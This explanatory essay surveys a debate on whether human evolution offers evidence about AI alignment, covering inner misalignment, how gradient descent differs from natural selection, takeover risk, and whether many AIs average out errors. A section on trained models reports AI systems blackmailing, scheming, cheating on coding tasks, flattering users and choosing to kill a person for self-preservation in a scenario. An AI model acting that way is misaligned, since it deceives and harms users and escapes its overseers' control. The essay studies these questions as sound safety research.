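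TekhneMakre thought there were signs that humanity's evolutionary success would end, and was repelled by the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of oneself, hoping instead for a future in which life no longer depends on copying DNA. Cannell called this argument circular because it used a prediction of failure as evidence of failure, and he held that only the past counts as evidence. TekhneMakre answered that people's stated intentions are facts about the present. Cannell had in effect conceded this in the comments on his own post. When a commenter asked about an AI whose developers could look inside it and see that it was plotting to kill them, he agreed that this would be valid evidence even though nobody had died yet.

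So the argument isn't circular, but TekhneMakre's evidence is weak because people who debate AI on LessWrong are much keener on leaving biology behind than most people are. In the surveys, most people want about two children. Cannell, who was about to become a father, said he hoped for some eventual "decoupling" from genes. When TekhneMakre called that hope misalignment, Cannell accepted that he was somewhat misaligned if fitness meant literal DNA, but said it hardly mattered because "I am not a species".

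By the end, TekhneMakre had given up the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, though not for Cannell's reasons. TekhneMakre argued that misalignment in the usual sense requires a creator with goals for the future that its creation then overrides, and that evolution has no such goals. On this view, evolution is more like a program that searches for faster computer chips, which can find excellent designs without having any goals for what happens to the chips afterwards. Cannell disagreed, arguing that any process that reliably pushes the world in one direction has a utility function, a measure of what it is optimising for.

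TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for what had happened to humans, where a process that selects strongly for one thing produces a planner that pursues another. Soares's argument depends only on this, so conceding that evolution had no goal does little to weaken it. The concession weakens Cannell's argument more. If evolution had no goal, it could not have succeeded at one, and "evolution solved alignment" can only mean that there are a great many humans.

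### Existence, and what to compare humans with

Katja Grace's broader standard is existence, which applies to genes, ideas that stick, tools that people copy and even rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Humanity has only Stone Age urges to work with, but it may well spread to other stars and last for an extremely long time, so by this standard it is doing remarkably well.

Gwern replied that this was another name for group selection, the idea that traits evolve because they benefit the group. Selection will favour individuals who are driving their group to extinction, as in the example of the shrinking population, provided they increase their share of the remaining population. The Price equation, the standard formula for how a trait changes between generations, has no term that favours a group for existing. Another commenter pointed out that survival and expansion are useful for almost any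 goal. An ambitious species would pursue them whether it cared about its genes, its art or its gods, so they are weak evidence that selection passed on any particular goal.

Whether individuals seem aligned also depends on what one compares them with. In his discussion with Cannell, Byrnes noted that people might have had no interest in their biological children or other kin, and humans look well aligned compared with creatures like that. They look badly misaligned if the comparison is with men who would offer their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. A father of two has more children than the indifferent creature would raise, but far fewer than the 200 or more that Bertold Wiesner may have fathered at his clinic. Byrnes saw no real disagreement here, since both comparisons are accurate.

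## What the human case implies for training AI

Suppose evolution partly succeeded and left most people with a lasting desire for children. Cannell takes this as good news for AI, while Soares takes the remaining gap as bad news. Both assume that natural selection resembles AI training closely enough for the human case to count as evidence, but Pope thinks it does not.

### Why people want children but not gene copies

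Pope describes every learning system as having three levels. The top level, which is the genome in a human and the training code in an AI, sets up the learning. The middle level stores what the system has learned, in the connections between a person's neurons or in an AI's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The bottom level is the moment-to-moment activity that applies this learning to the current situation. Natural selection changes only the genome. It can alter how a brain learns and which experiences its reward circuitry reinforces, but it can directly set the connections only in simple circuits, like the ones that regulate the heartbeat. AI training, by contrast, uses gradient descent to change the weights directly.

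Ancestral humans also had no concept of inclusive fitness for selection to work on, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007. Pope thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if the circuitry they had made people value fitness once biologists described it. He compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by choosing only the shape of the fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. He is more hopeful about AI, because an AI will presumably have a concept of human values while developers are still training it.

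Pope's explanation also fits evolution's partial success. James Payor, arguing with Pope in the comments on Soares's essay about fitness maximisers, pointed out that ancestral people had a sense of the "multitude of my descendants" and the power of their families. Pope agreed, and said it was no coincidence that modern people are more likely to value those things than fitness itself. On this account, people want children but not gene copies because their ancestors could think about children but not about genes.

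Pope explains ice cream in the same way, step by step:

1. Ancestors who happened to eat food high in sugar, fat or salt tended to reproduce more.
2. Selection therefore favoured reward circuitry that made people seek out such food.
3. The same circuitry responds when a modern person eats ice cream.
4. The reward makes that person more inclined to eat ice cream again, which is what we call liking it.
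5. Companies can make money from foods that people learn to crave, so they produce more of them.

Without the reward in the third step, nobody would come to like ice cream. Pope concludes that the lesson for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. He also argues that ancestral and modern people are two separate training runs on different data, because a child born today learns what to like in a world that already has ice cream. In his view, ice cream therefore isn't an example of a trained system going wrong in a new environment.

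This explanation works well for ice cream, which people have to taste before they crave it, but less well for contraception. A couple who hear about condoms for the first time can decide to use them that evening, without ever having been rewarded for it, because they already want sex and don't want another baby. An AI that can plan might likewise choose an action its training never rewarded if the action serves something it already wants. Developers would then need to know what the AI wants as well as what they have rewarded.

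### What gradient descent adjusts

Payor accepted that evolution and gradient descent differ but thought the analogy still held. He argued that no separate part of a network holds its values, so gradient descent can't work on them directly. Like evolution, it makes whatever small changes improve the score, regardless of how the improvement comes about. He expected this to build up a mess that later training would not clean up. As possible evidence, he cited the difficulty of retraining a language model to fill in missing text in the middle of a passage, a task that is apparently easy for a model trained on it from the start.

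Pope replied that his argument didn't depend on gradient descent being elegant. Evolution had to work through a second learning process, the one inside each brain, and AI training does not. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make the same case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. Knowing the objective used to train the algorithm may not help you much in predicting the network's quirks, but you can predict far more if you know the objective and data used to train the network itself. They give the example that a person who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very likely come to think so too.

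Pope and the Mechanize founders are right that the extra layer made evolution's control over human motives unusually loose. But removing it does not answer Payor's argument, because a training score depends only on what a network does. If a chatbot that wants to help people and one that wants their approval give the same answers in training, the scores can't favour the one that wants to help.

Pope argues that human values are easy for a network to learn and to use in its decisions, so an AI would acquire them well before it could destroy civilisation. Soares agrees that an AI will easily learn what people value, but he doesn't expect it to care. He imagines developers training an AI on a vast record of John von Neumann's thoughts until it reasons as von Neumann did. That reasoning might lead it to notice that it isn't human, and to ask what it wants and how far this overlaps with what its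 makers want. Which of them is right depends on how networks generalise, and the history of human genes can't settle that.

### Inborn rewards and parental care

In "AI is easy to control", Pope and Belrose argue that inborn reward circuits reliably give people parental instincts, empathy for friends and a desire for revenge, even though the circuits are easy to fool and must be simple enough for the genome to specify. They therefore expect developers to do at least as well with a network whose every weight they can adjust.

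This argument compares AI training with learning in a brain, not with natural selection, so it is consistent with Pope's rejection of the evolution analogy. But if Pope is right, the results of human evolution aren't evidence about how AI will turn out, so Cannell can't cite the world's eight billion people as a good sign and Soares can't cite condoms as a bad one. Both could still cite how a brain with particular rewards comes to care about a child.

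Byrnes also prefers the comparison with learning in a brain, but is much more pessimistic about what it implies. His *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) responds to the essay, which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent. He did not understand the essay's claim that developers "are the innate reward system" of an AI. Belrose replied that it meant only that developers directly update the AI's neural circuitry. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks criticised parts of the essay but agreed that evolution is in many respects a misleading analogy.

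A developer can adjust every weight in a model without knowing which adjustments will produce something like parental love. Byrnes hopes to borrow from human social drives when designing AI, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he says that writing code to give an AI good social motives is an unsolved problem. Selection shaped human reward circuits over a huge number of generations, as parents whose circuits failed them left fewer surviving children. Even these circuits don't guarantee care, since forager parents have let some newborns die.

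Sotala's comparison is more cautious. He thinks training an AI to care about human values is more like selecting humans to care about their offspring, which worked, than like selecting them for inclusive fitness. Gao still thought natural selection was a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment.

Sotala's comparison is better than the one with fitness, since the learner can have a concept of human values, as it can of children. It is weaker in another respect, because developers often train AI systems on people's judgements of their answers, and an answer can win approval without helping anyone. Selection for parental care depended on whether children survived, and a parent could not improve a child's chances by only appearing to care.

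### Whether partial caring is enough

Soares grants that people love their children, but he claims that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about their genes, the future would not be particularly good. The best outcome by any one standard is often extreme, and at the extremes, the best outcomes by two similar standards can be very different. So a mismatch that hardly mattered in training could matter enormously once the AI had the power to pursue what it wants.

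For example, suppose an AI has 100 units of resources, and gets 1 unit of satisfaction from each unit it spends on real human friendship and 1.1 from each unit it spends on a simulated imitation. It will spend all 100 on the imitation, although its values looked almost right. If returns diminish instead, so that the satisfaction from each option grows with the square root of the spending on it, the AI does best by spending about 45 units on real friendship and 55 on the imitation.

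Turner thought that Soares's argument proved too much. He imagined a copy of himself that also valued coffee, at $40 a month, and doubted that the two of them would seriously conflict if one became very powerful. But the copy shares Turner's other values and has one extra want that costs $40 a month, whereas Soares's AI has a distorted version of the main want and never gets enough of it. Turner's example therefore shows that some differences in values stay small when one party becomes very powerful, but not that all of them do. People's desire for children is limited, like the copy's desire for coffee, since most want about two and then stop.

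Turner also questioned whether human values are as hard to transmit as Soares supposes. Every child's brain forms them somehow, so at least one kind of learning system acquires them readily. This is encouraging for an AI that learns as people do, but it is weaker evidence about one that learns differently.

In the comments on Cannell's post, Byrnes separated four claims that people tend to run together. Suppose that developers train a system by rewarding it for X:

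1. The system will not necessarily want X.
2. The system can't possibly want X.
3. Unless the developers make a special effort, the system will probably fail catastrophically to achieve X at all. (Byrnes left the probability blank for each reader to fill in.)
4. If the system ends up wanting something that isn't X but is closely related to it, it will still bring about a lot of X.

Byrnes expected almost everyone to accept the first claim and reject the second, but Cannell resisted even the first. In his view, a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted fitness as explicitly as anyone could before the term was coined in 1964.

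The disagreement about AI is over the third and fourth claims. Byrnes guessed that Soares would put the probability of catastrophic failure at about 90 percent. Byrnes himself put it at about 50 percent for the kind of AI he expects, but he thought evolution was too different from that AI to be useful evidence either way. The growth of humanity is one case where the fourth claim has held so far. Byrnes believed the claim would fail spectacularly in many cases, especially once an agent can invent new technology and reshape itself and the world. Cannell mostly agreed that whether it holds depends on the details, so his optimism needs further support.

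### One AI or many

Cannell compares the evolution of genes with the evolution of technology, in which researchers keep the ideas that work and combine them into new designs. In this comparison, training a network corresponds to learning within a single brain. Since evolution aligned humanity as a whole but not many of its individuals, he expects technology to produce AI systems that are well aligned as a whole, even if some of them aren't.

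He concedes that this comparison no longer holds if one AI suddenly takes over. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he likens that to a single medieval person conquering the world by magic and remaking it to suit themselves. He gives the resulting world a 50 to 90 percent chance of still scoring reasonably well on fitness, and accepts that the remaining 10 to 50 percent is a high risk of doom. He thinks a takeover by one AI is unlikely, and argues that a large population is almost always better aligned than its typical member because individual errors average out.

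Averaging does help if the errors are independent. Suppose each AI benefits people by 1 unit on average, but with a random error that follows a bell curve and has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that the outcome for people is the average of what all the AIs do. The chance that the outcome is harmful is then:

| Number of AIs | If errors are independent | If all are copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
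| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 100 | 16% | 46% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 46% |

Averaging a hundred independent errors reduces the standard deviation from 10 to 1 because the errors partly cancel, but it stays at 10 for a hundred copies of one model, which all make the same error. Partly shared errors are nearly as bad here. If half of the variance comes from a source common to all the AIs, the chance of harm is still about 44 percent with 10,000 of them. Averaging also can't correct a shared bias. If each AI did 1 unit of harm on average, a larger population would only make harm more likely.

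Pope notes that developers train most models on human text, much of it from the same collection of web pages. He gives this as a reason to expect AIs to resemble people, but it is also a reason to expect them to share mistakes. Developers' use of many copies of each model is another. Human errors aren't independent either. Birth rates have fallen in most of the world within a few decades, as people in very different countries responded to similar changes.

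Cannell could answer that natural selection will eventually favour people who keep having children. A commenter under his post accepted that for humans but saw no equivalent for AI, since nothing automatically removes systems that don't serve human ethics. Cannell replied that ideas compete as genes do, and that the people building AI have values shaped by thousands of years of culture. But the AI designs that spread fastest may be the ones that sell best or score highest on tests, which aren't necessarily the ones that serve people best. Selection among humans also takes generations, and AIs might change too fast for such a slow correction to work.

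### Sudden jumps in ability

Pope uses the same two levels of learning to explain humanity's sudden rise. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans pass some of it on through culture, and even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers don't delete billions of steps of learning after each small change to their training code, so Pope sees no similar gain for AI from keeping learning that used to be lost.

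He does think AI could improve very quickly by other routes, such as AIs doing AI research or gathering their own data, but he expects alignment methods to keep working if that happens. In 2023 he listed eight such methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and didn't expect catastrophic interference between any method and any advance. His judgement was about known techniques and may not hold for AIs that learn mostly by themselves.

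Byrnes concentrates on this possibility in his 2025 review of the sharp left turn debate. The review opens with what he calls autonomous learning, in which a system keeps discovering things without anyone supplying the answers. Humans developed science and technology this way. Pope is right that people became more capable by improving their own "training data", but they also produced that data themselves. An AI that could do the same would resemble humanity in the way that worries Soares, even if gradient descent is nothing like natural selection.

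### Evidence from trained models

Yudkowsky and Soares cite several incidents as signs that AIs have "alien drives". Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. In a hypothetical scenario, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human and rare.

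Their answer is a good objection to the word "alien", but a model can be misaligned without being alien. A developer who wanted a helpful assistant doesn't want one that blackmails people, even if blackmail is a human thing to do. Training may well have rewarded cheating and flattery, since cheating can pass a test and flattery pleases users, so both fit Pope's account at least as well as Yudkowsky and Soares's. If so, these behaviors show how hard it is to follow Pope's advice not to reward bad actions, rather than showing that the models have hidden goals of their own.

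Yudkowsky and Soares also discount friendly behaviour by AI models, because developers trained the models until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anybody's kindness the same way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. However, we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about what people are like, and the two sides disagree about whether similar knowledge applies to AI.

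Barnett and colleagues complain that a theory compatible with any behaviour by present models can't be tested. A reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to their insisting on empirical evidence alone. Barnett and colleagues also point out that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI found and fixed problems. They expect this to continue, because AIs will pass through a long middle stage in which they are hard to control but can't take over the world, much like Microsoft today. A LessWrong reader accepted that developers are learning to align weak models a little better, but said that the first attempt with a model strong enough to take over still has to succeed. The progress is evidence about the kinds of model that developers have been able to test and correct. How far it extends to stronger models depends on whether the middle stage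 lasts long enough and whether problems appear during it.

Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* offers an explanation of why the two sides read the same behaviour so differently. He argues that human brains have an "Approval Reward", roughly the satisfaction of doing what other people would admire, and that it plays a very large part in morality and in how people see themselves. Optimists expect powerful AIs to have something similar, as he thinks today's language models do, while pessimists expect them to pursue their goals without it.
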